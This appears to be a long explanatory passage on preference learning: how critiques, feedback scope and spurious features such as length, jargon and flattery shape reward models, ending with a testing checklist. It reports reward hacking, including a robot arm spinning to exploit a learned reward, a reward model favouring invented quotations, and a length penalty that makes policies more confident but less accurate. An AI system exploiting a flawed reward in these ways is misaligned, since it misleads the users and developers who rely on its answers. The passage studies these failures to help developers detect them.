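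Four people judged the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. On the scale used for chess ratings, models trained on ordinary comparisons of two responses scored 1465, and those trained on the stepwise revisions scored 1634. That gap corresponds to winning about 73% of direct comparisons, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. Having more pairs was not the main reason for the gain, since the stepwise method still scored 1620 when the researchers limited it to the same number of pairs.

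The critiques took little extra time. Annotators spent 419 seconds on a pair of responses when they only chose the better one, and 455 seconds when they also highlighted passages. Most of that time presumably went into reading, so the extra work would be a larger share of the total for short responses.

Annotators agreed moderately about which response was better (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all about exactly which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to list every fault, so one might well accept a complaint that another made. This is another reason not to treat a missing mark as a judgment, since the passage may be good or the annotator may have stopped looking.

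Ordinary users write critiques too, in replies such as "that's not what I asked". *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collected 1,000 such remarks from real conversations and asked two models to revise the criticized responses. The larger model fixed the user's complaint in 70% of cases without seeing the remark and 89% after seeing it. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. These numbers are approximate, because a model decided whether each revision had fixed the complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (0.24). In a separate test with planted errors, agreement was much better (0.81), and feedback raised the larger model's rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

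Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at real complaints that only the revision written with feedback had fixed. They asked a stronger model which revision was better overall. It chose the one with the fix in 34% of cases for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. A developer who keeps only the revisions an AI judge prefers may therefore discard fixes that users asked for.

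### How far does a critique apply?

Suppose an evaluator reads Response A, which gives the date of the peace and adds a sentence about treaties, and writes "Too long". The comment could mean at least three things.

| Meaning of "too long" | Next question about a date | Request for an essay on the war |
|---|---|---|
| This answer should have been shorter | No change | No change |
| Answers about dates should be shorter | Shorter | No change |
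| All answers should be shorter | Shorter | Shorter |

All three call for the same revision of Response A, so the learner can't tell from the revised answer which one was meant. When the developer trains the model on that answer, the effect on other prompts depends on how the model happens to generalize.

Many complaints apply only to the user who makes them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge whether each user's remark should affect the answers other people get to the same question, and only 47.9% of the remarks met that test. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan. The remark is useful for this user, but a model that learned from it would start giving vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

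*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model applies feedback too widely, and developed a method, C3PO, to address the problem. One piece of feedback was to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. C3PO turns a sentence of feedback like this into training data.

1. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies, such as a request for a queue in Python.
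2. GPT-4 also writes prompts that look similar but fall outside it, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" The researchers add unrelated prompts, for instance about the Haitian revolution.
3. The model answers all of them. For the prompts to which the feedback applies, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback.
4. Training minimizes

DPO loss on the relevant prompts + λ₁ × imitation loss on the unrelated prompts + λ₂ × imitation loss on the similar ones.

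The DPO term trains the model to prefer its revised answers. The imitation terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train it to keep giving its original answers everywhere else.

The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter model. The middle column shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, with a maximum of 1. The last column shows how much its behavior changed where the feedback did not apply, so lower is better.

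| Method | Follows relevant feedback | Changes other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but the model first considers whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| DPO on the relevant prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt made the model follow it most closely, but also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. C3PO avoided most of those changes, but the resulting model followed the feedback somewhat less closely. Newer models are probably better at recognizing when an instruction applies, but training only on relevant examples still leaves the behavior on other prompts unconstrained.

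C3PO doesn't determine how widely a complaint like "too long" should apply. The researchers chose feedback meant for only some contexts, and the Python example states its scope explicitly. Given only "too long", GPT-4 would have to guess the scope, and training would then teach the model to follow that guess. Only the evaluator can supply the scope, and asking takes a few seconds: "Would you want this change in every answer, in answers to similar questions, or only here?"

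### When the critique is wrong

A wrong critique can introduce a new error, whereas a wrong comparison reverses one pair. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a case in which a critic correctly noticed that an answer was wrong, but gave such a poor suggestion that the revision was wrong too. Finding a fault and repairing it are different skills, and human evaluators can also have only one of them. An annotator may see that a paragraph on tax law is confusing without being able to correct it.

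The same work reports that 96.2% of 600 sampled critiques judged the original answer correctly. All 600 had led from a wrong answer to a right one, so the figure doesn't measure how often the critic was wrong overall. About one in 26 of these successful revisions followed a mistaken judgment, so a successful revision doesn't guarantee that the critique was sound.

In mathematics or programming, an automatic check can reject a bad revision before the model learns from it. For a question of tone, the check is usually another model's assessment, and Huang and colleagues warn that training may reinforce any bias in that assessment. A fluent critique can also make a matter of taste sound like an error. The doubts about people's stated reasons for their choices also apply to critiques.

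The learner also has to understand the critique. "The tone is a little stiff" is useful only if the learner can tell a stiff sentence from a relaxed one. The simplest test is to ask for a revision and read it. If the learner can't fix the problem when given the critique, training on its revision won't teach it to avoid the problem without the critique.

### Writing a critique that a learner can use

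The table shows three vague critiques with a rewrite of each. The second critique is about the message to a colleague whose father has died, and the third is about a chatbot's answer on tax law.

| Vague | Usable |
|---|---|
| "Too long." | "Delete the second sentence. When a user asks only for a date, give the date and stop." |
| "Cold." | "Cut the sentence about how long grief lasts. It would be fine if the colleague had asked." |
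| "Confusing." | "I can't tell from the third paragraph who has to pay. I don't know the rule, so check it before rewriting." |

Each usable version quotes or points to the words at fault and states the requirement. The first two also limit where the change applies. The third leaves out the correction because the evaluator doesn't know it, and inventing one would do more harm than giving none.

Evaluators should put the most serious fault first and label it as such, so that the learner doesn't have to guess which fault matters most. They should also say what must stay. A reviser told only that Response A is too long might shorten it to "The 1640s", and adding "Keep the month and year" prevents that. If evaluators have checked a quality and found no problem, they can put a tick beside it to show that they approved it and didn't just leave it unmentioned.

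After the model revises the response, the evaluator should see both versions and confirm that the new one is better. This takes little time, since the evaluator already knows the original, and it catches both misunderstandings and bad advice. It also produces a pairwise comparison whose main difference is known. The developer should record which critique led to which change. Wang and colleagues had several critiques for each response in HelpSteer3 but no record of which ones the editors had used, so they had to infer this from the editors' summaries of their changes.

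Before training on many critiques of the same kind, the developer can train on a few and compare the model's answers before and after. If the critique is "too long", the comparison should include questions about dates, where answers should get shorter, and requests for essays, where they should stay the same.

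## Testing which quality the model learned

Even good labels and clear critiques don't guarantee that a model learns the intended quality. Developers usually test a reward model on *held-out* comparisons, which they set aside before training, by counting how often it picks the same winner as the evaluator. These comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so a spurious feature that accompanied preferred responses in training usually accompanies them in the test too. If the correct answer is also the longer one in 95 of 100 held-out pairs about dates, a reward model that only counts words will score 95%.

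### High accuracy, poor behavior

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with three simulated robots. One had to move the tip of its arm to a target, another to feed a patient with a spoon, and the third to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A program calculated the true reward for each task and used it to label pairs of movements.

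For each task, the researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 pairs of new movements. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, trained on the learned reward | Success, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
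| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning successfully optimized the learned reward, but that reward was wrong. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward earned an average of 45.0 under it, while the policy that usually reached the target earned only 3.4.

That policy folded the robot's arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, faster joint movement was weakly correlated with higher reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The weight had little effect on ordinary movements, and the model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach. At extreme speeds that the training data didn't contain, the same small weight produced a large reward.

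The feeding robot's reward model learned roughly the signed distance from the mouth instead of the absolute distance. Let d be the spoon's position in centimeters, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. A simplified true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, and the learned reward resembled −d. Both rewards are higher at 10 centimeters in front of the mouth than at 30. At 20 centimeters behind the mouth, however, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head and even behind it. Nearly all the recorded movements approached from the front, so the held-out pairs hardly tested the difference between the two rewards.

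The number of comparisons makes the data look more varied than it was. Exactly 52,326 pairs can be formed from 324 movements, so the reward model was probably trained on only a few hundred distinct movements. Comparing the same movements again would not have added information about what happens behind the head.

Tien and colleagues also varied the reward model's inputs. Removing irrelevant ones, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, because the model was misusing a relevant input, the spoon's position. In a case of hidden context, hiding the food from the feeding robot's reward model cut success from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Some kinds of label noise also led to much worse policies without lowering test accuracy.

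These reward models were small networks trained from scratch, while reward models built on language models start with far more knowledge. But accuracy is an imperfect guide for those models too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with ten reward models whose training labels contained different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 when the scores were used only to select among the policy's responses, and 0.61 when they were used for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

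Chance can also affect which quality a model learns. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops, so in recordings where the agent stops at the goal, calm water predicts success. When they repeated the training five times, some runs learned the real goal and others the spurious one. Their method of choosing comparisons seemed to reduce the failures, though the statistical evidence was weak. Developers should therefore test the particular reward model they will use, since another trained in the same way may have learned something different.

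A simple first step is to split held-out accuracy by a feature such as response length. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did this for FsfairX, an open reward model, in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. On RewardBench, FsfairX was right 95.1% of the time when the preferred response was the longer one, but only 77.9% when it was the shorter one. For a smaller model, GRM, the figures were 89.9% and 89.3%. A gap like FsfairX's could mean that the model learned to favor length, but the pairs with shorter winners may also be harder.

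### Changing one feature at a time

A developer can test whether length itself affects the score by giving the trained reward model pairs of responses that differ only in length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to contain more of it. In the jargon example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

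Rewriting can also make unintended changes, such as making the text more polished. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the altered answer to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites, since both should have any general polish.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers compared the people's choices with those of four reward models, using two measures:

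- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently.

A reward model's skew can match people's even when the model is often wrong. Suppose the model prefers the longer answer in pairs 1 to 6 of ten, and people prefer it in pairs 5 to 10. Both have a skew of 60%, but they disagree on eight pairs, so miscalibration is 80%.

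On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. They preferred list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked it nearly as much, so miscalibration was only about 15%. A high skew is therefore not necessarily a fault. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judges in this test are now outdated, but anyone can repeat it with a newer one.

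The training data helps explain the results. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, only slightly more than half. Yet reward models trained on such data favored jargon far more than people did. Across the five features, the correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' verdicts on the edited pairs and −0.12 with people's verdicts.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual pairs to the training data. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, rewrote the losing response to include it, and kept the original winner. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

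The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection. The original models scored lists about as favorably as people did and sycophancy somewhat less favorably, so training them against these features moved them away from human judgment. With 100 pairs per feature, a change of four or five points is only a few pairs, so the small changes in either direction are uncertain. The average RewardBench score stayed about the same, so someone checking only that benchmark would have missed both the improvement for jargon and the possible harm for sycophancy.

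People who judge the answers can also mistake a confident tone for accuracy, so for factual questions the developer should check the model's answers against an answer key as well.

### Searching for features nobody listed

The researchers chose the five features themselves, so the test couldn't have found a preference for anything else, such as the place names in Response A. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such features in text classifiers, which assign labels to text.

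1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false. For the Westphalia answers, the code might check whether a response contains "Münster".
2. A program runs the code on all the examples and tests whether the pattern goes along with a label. The pattern has to pass on one part of the data and again on another.
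3. The program looks at examples in which the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. If the classifier still tends to predict the associated label, it may be relying on the pattern.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of some examples without changing their meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, a second language model checks the meaning, and the researchers see whether the classifier's prediction changes.

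The last two steps are necessary because a classifier may ignore a pattern in its training data. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the word "never" is correlated with the label "contradiction". Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns of this kind and tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same data. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. When they tested a sentiment classifier, none of the patterns they found affected it.

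The case study on preference data, which used RewardBench 2, included only the first two steps. It can show which patterns are associated with the preferred responses, but not whether any reward model uses them.

*RewardExplainer* applies an editing test to reward models directly. A language model suggests why one response scored higher than another. The researchers then have the suggested behavior added to the lower-scoring response and removed from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. GPT-4o's suggestions passed both checks 35 to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Explainers trained on the results of these checks reached 38 to 48%. Most explanations still failed, so even a plausible explanation of a reward model's scores needs to be tested by editing the responses.

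Such searches can find features that few people would think to list. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy of Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used reward model. Of 17 candidate features, the model rewarded ten that a strong language-model judge rated negatively, including triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official, and made-up supporting details. An answer about the Peace of Westphalia could therefore score higher by including a made-up remark from one of the negotiators.

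### What the policy does with the reward

Edited responses show how a reward model reacts to changes someone thought to make. A policy in training can produce other combinations, as the spinning robot arm did, so the developer also has to read what the policy writes.

The quickest test is *best-of-N selection*. The starting model writes, say, 16 responses to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If the selected responses are longer and more confident than average but no more accurate, the reward model is favoring the wrong qualities. Reinforcement learning is a stronger test because it can push the policy toward responses that the starting model would almost never write.

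Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test a common remedy for long answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted a penalty for length:

r′ = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

A token is a word or part of a word. With λ = 8, a response of 200 tokens loses 16 points and one of 150 loses 12, a difference of 4 points in favor of the shorter response. The researchers ran the training four times at each of three values of λ. They then asked the model trivia questions and had it state how likely its answer was to be correct.

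| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered it a success. But trivia answers became much less accurate, while the model became slightly more confident in them. *Calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.25 to 0.41. Training without the penalty barely changed any of these measures, so the penalty caused the loss of accuracy and calibration.

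The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty further reduces the reward for hedged answers, and the policy can get a higher reward by sounding sure.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that this explanation is correct. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the gap between them grew mostly because the model gave more wrong answers. The researchers didn't trace how the penalty reduced accuracy, and it may have done so through something other than confidence. The results also come from one small model, and the true accuracy at λ = 8 could plausibly be between 29 and 52%.

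Penalizing length might also make a model more sycophantic. In a separate study of 14,375 responses by eight models to people who had behaved badly, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, the model didn't become significantly more likely to change its answers when a user objected.

### Why a fixed test set can't identify a cure

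When a developer removes a preference for length from a reward model, the trained policy can change in several ways. In a cure, its answers get better and no other spurious feature changes. In a displacement, another spurious feature changes and its answers do not improve. In an overcorrection, its answers get worse although no other spurious feature changes, often because length was correlated with something useful.

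Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test set can reliably tell these outcomes apart, even if the test set includes the true quality of every response. Suppose the only thing that matters is accuracy, but the reward is

r = length + confidence + accuracy,

with each feature measured in standard deviations. The correction removes length and leaves confidence + accuracy. In the test set, the three features are unrelated to one another.

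The effect on the policy also depends on the starting model, and the test set contains no information about it. A reward for length moves the policy toward the starting model's longer responses, along with whatever those responses usually contain. Removing the reward for length reverses this. If the features follow a normal distribution and β, the price of drifting from the starting model, is 1, then

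change in confidence = −(correlation between length and confidence)

change in accuracy = −(correlation between length and accuracy),

where both correlations are those in the starting model's responses. The table follows the proof, with one sign reversed so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
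|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Cure |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Displacement |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so any score on the test set is the same too. Adding pairs or features to the test set doesn't help. The exception is a test set sampled from the starting model, which lets a developer estimate the outcome by giving more weight to responses that training would favor. The estimate is unreliable if those responses are rare in the sample.

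Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model still picks the same winners, but the policy stays closer to the starting model, as if β had doubled. So if answers get shorter after the correction, the reason may only be that training was weaker.

To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to train or select one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then compare the true quality of their responses and the average level of each spurious feature that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough, which is nearly true by definition because these quantities define the outcomes. True quality is hard to measure in practice. An answer key is enough for dates, but a condolence message needs human judges or a model that doesn't share the reward model's preferences. The result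 also covers only the features on the developer's list, so a developer can report at most that none of those has taken over.

The researchers then surveyed 30 published remedies for biases in preference learning. Five made the true quality worse in at least one setting, although for two this emerged only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Twelve others improved the policy, but their developers hadn't measured enough other features to rule out a side effect. The developers of the remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality, and none of the developers measured its confidence. Some of these remedies may well work without side effects, but the published evidence doesn't establish that.

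### Correcting scores without retraining

Some corrections adjust a trained reward model's scores without retraining it. The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty for each character in the response. Another uses *locally weighted regression* to estimate the typical score for responses of each length, then subtracts that estimate.

Shinoda and colleagues instead change the activity of fewer than 2% of the reward model's neurons. They choose neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, the number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. When the model scores a response, they replace each chosen neuron's activity with its median over 500 examples.

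They compared the three corrections on RM-Bench, which includes pairs where the better response has the more elaborate style and pairs where it has the plainer one. They also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the results for FsfairX. The win rate is length-adjusted and measured against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Correction | Accuracy, elaborate response is better | Accuracy, plain response is better | Overall accuracy | Policy's win rate | Policy's average length (characters) |
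|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| Regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% | 43.1% | 1,929 |
| Neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% | 39.5% | 2,345 |

The regression left overall accuracy unchanged at 71.3% but reversed the bias. The original reward model did badly when the plain response was better, and the corrected one did badly when the elaborate response was better.

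Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids this trade-off, but for FsfairX that is largely because the method changed so little. The reward model still did no better than chance when the plain response was better, and the policy's answers were only 1% shorter than without the correction and still 19% longer than the starting model's. The policy's win rate did improve, as it did when the researchers used GRM to train the same Llama model, so the method may be suppressing something unhelpful. But a win rate doesn't show whether the answers also became more assertive. The same objection applies to the fixed penalty, which had the best adjusted win rate in the table. That kind of correction made the policy less accurate in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

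Lamparth and colleagues also tested the regression on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. That figure pools responses to different prompts, but a policy is rewarded for choosing among responses to the same prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for either longer or shorter answers. On math problems, all five favored longer answers, and one became 3.6 points less accurate at selecting a solution.

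Pooling prompts is also misleading because each prompt's scores contain an arbitrary constant. Developers should calculate the correlation separately for each prompt and then average the results.

### A checklist for the Westphalia question

Suppose a developer wants to reward a chatbot only for accuracy when it answers questions about dates. The reward model has trained on pairs like A and B, in which the correct answer was usually longer and more confident.

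1. List the features that shouldn't affect the score, such as length, confidence, agreement with the user and place names. Collect 500 questions about dates that weren't in the training data, together with an answer key. Add some requests for essays, where answers should stay long.

2. Split the held-out pairs by whether the correct answer is longer or shorter, and by whether it is more or less confident. If few pairs resemble C and D, where the short, hedged answer is correct, write more of them.

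3. Edit one feature at a time and record the change in score. Use many questions, since a single one may be unusual. Suppose the average results are as follows.

| Edit | Change the developer wants | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 1648 with 1658 | Large drop | −1.0 |
| Add a true sentence about the treaties | None | +1.5 |
| Delete "I think" | None | +0.8 |

The reward model penalizes the wrong year. But if the effects are additive, a long, confident answer with the wrong year still scores 1.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.3 points higher than a short, hedged one with the right year. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the wrong answer then has a 79% chance of being preferred.

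4. Show the same edited pairs to people, without telling them which version has been changed. If they also prefer the extra sentence, the preference may have come from the labels, and the instructions to annotators need attention. If they don't, the reward model has probably exaggerated a weak pattern in the data.

5. Collect wrong answers that scored highly and ask a language model what they have in common. Test each suggestion by adding the feature to some answers and removing it from others, and put any that pass on the list.

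6. Have the starting model write 16 answers to each question, and compare the highest-scoring answer with one picked at random. With 500 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. If selection makes answers longer but no more accurate, fix the reward model before going further.

7. Train one policy with the original reward and one with the correction, several times each. Check the spread of the reward model's scores as well, so that weaker training doesn't pass for a cure. Suppose the developer tries a length penalty and gets these averages.

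| Measure | Original reward | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dates | 72% | 64% |
| Words per answer about a date | 45 | 12 |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 90% |
| Words per essay | 700 | 350 |

The penalty has solved the problem it was meant to solve, but it has also made the answers less accurate and more confident, and halved the length of the essays. So the developer shouldn't use it in this form.

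8. Try the correction at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. If one of these makes the dates more accurate than the original reward did, the full penalty was too strong. If none does, length was probably carrying something useful, and pairs such as C and D are a better remedy because they teach the reward model when a short answer deserves to win.

9. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family, since the same correction can help one and harm another. Then run the one-feature edits again on answers from the newly trained policy, which may have habits that none of the earlier answers had.
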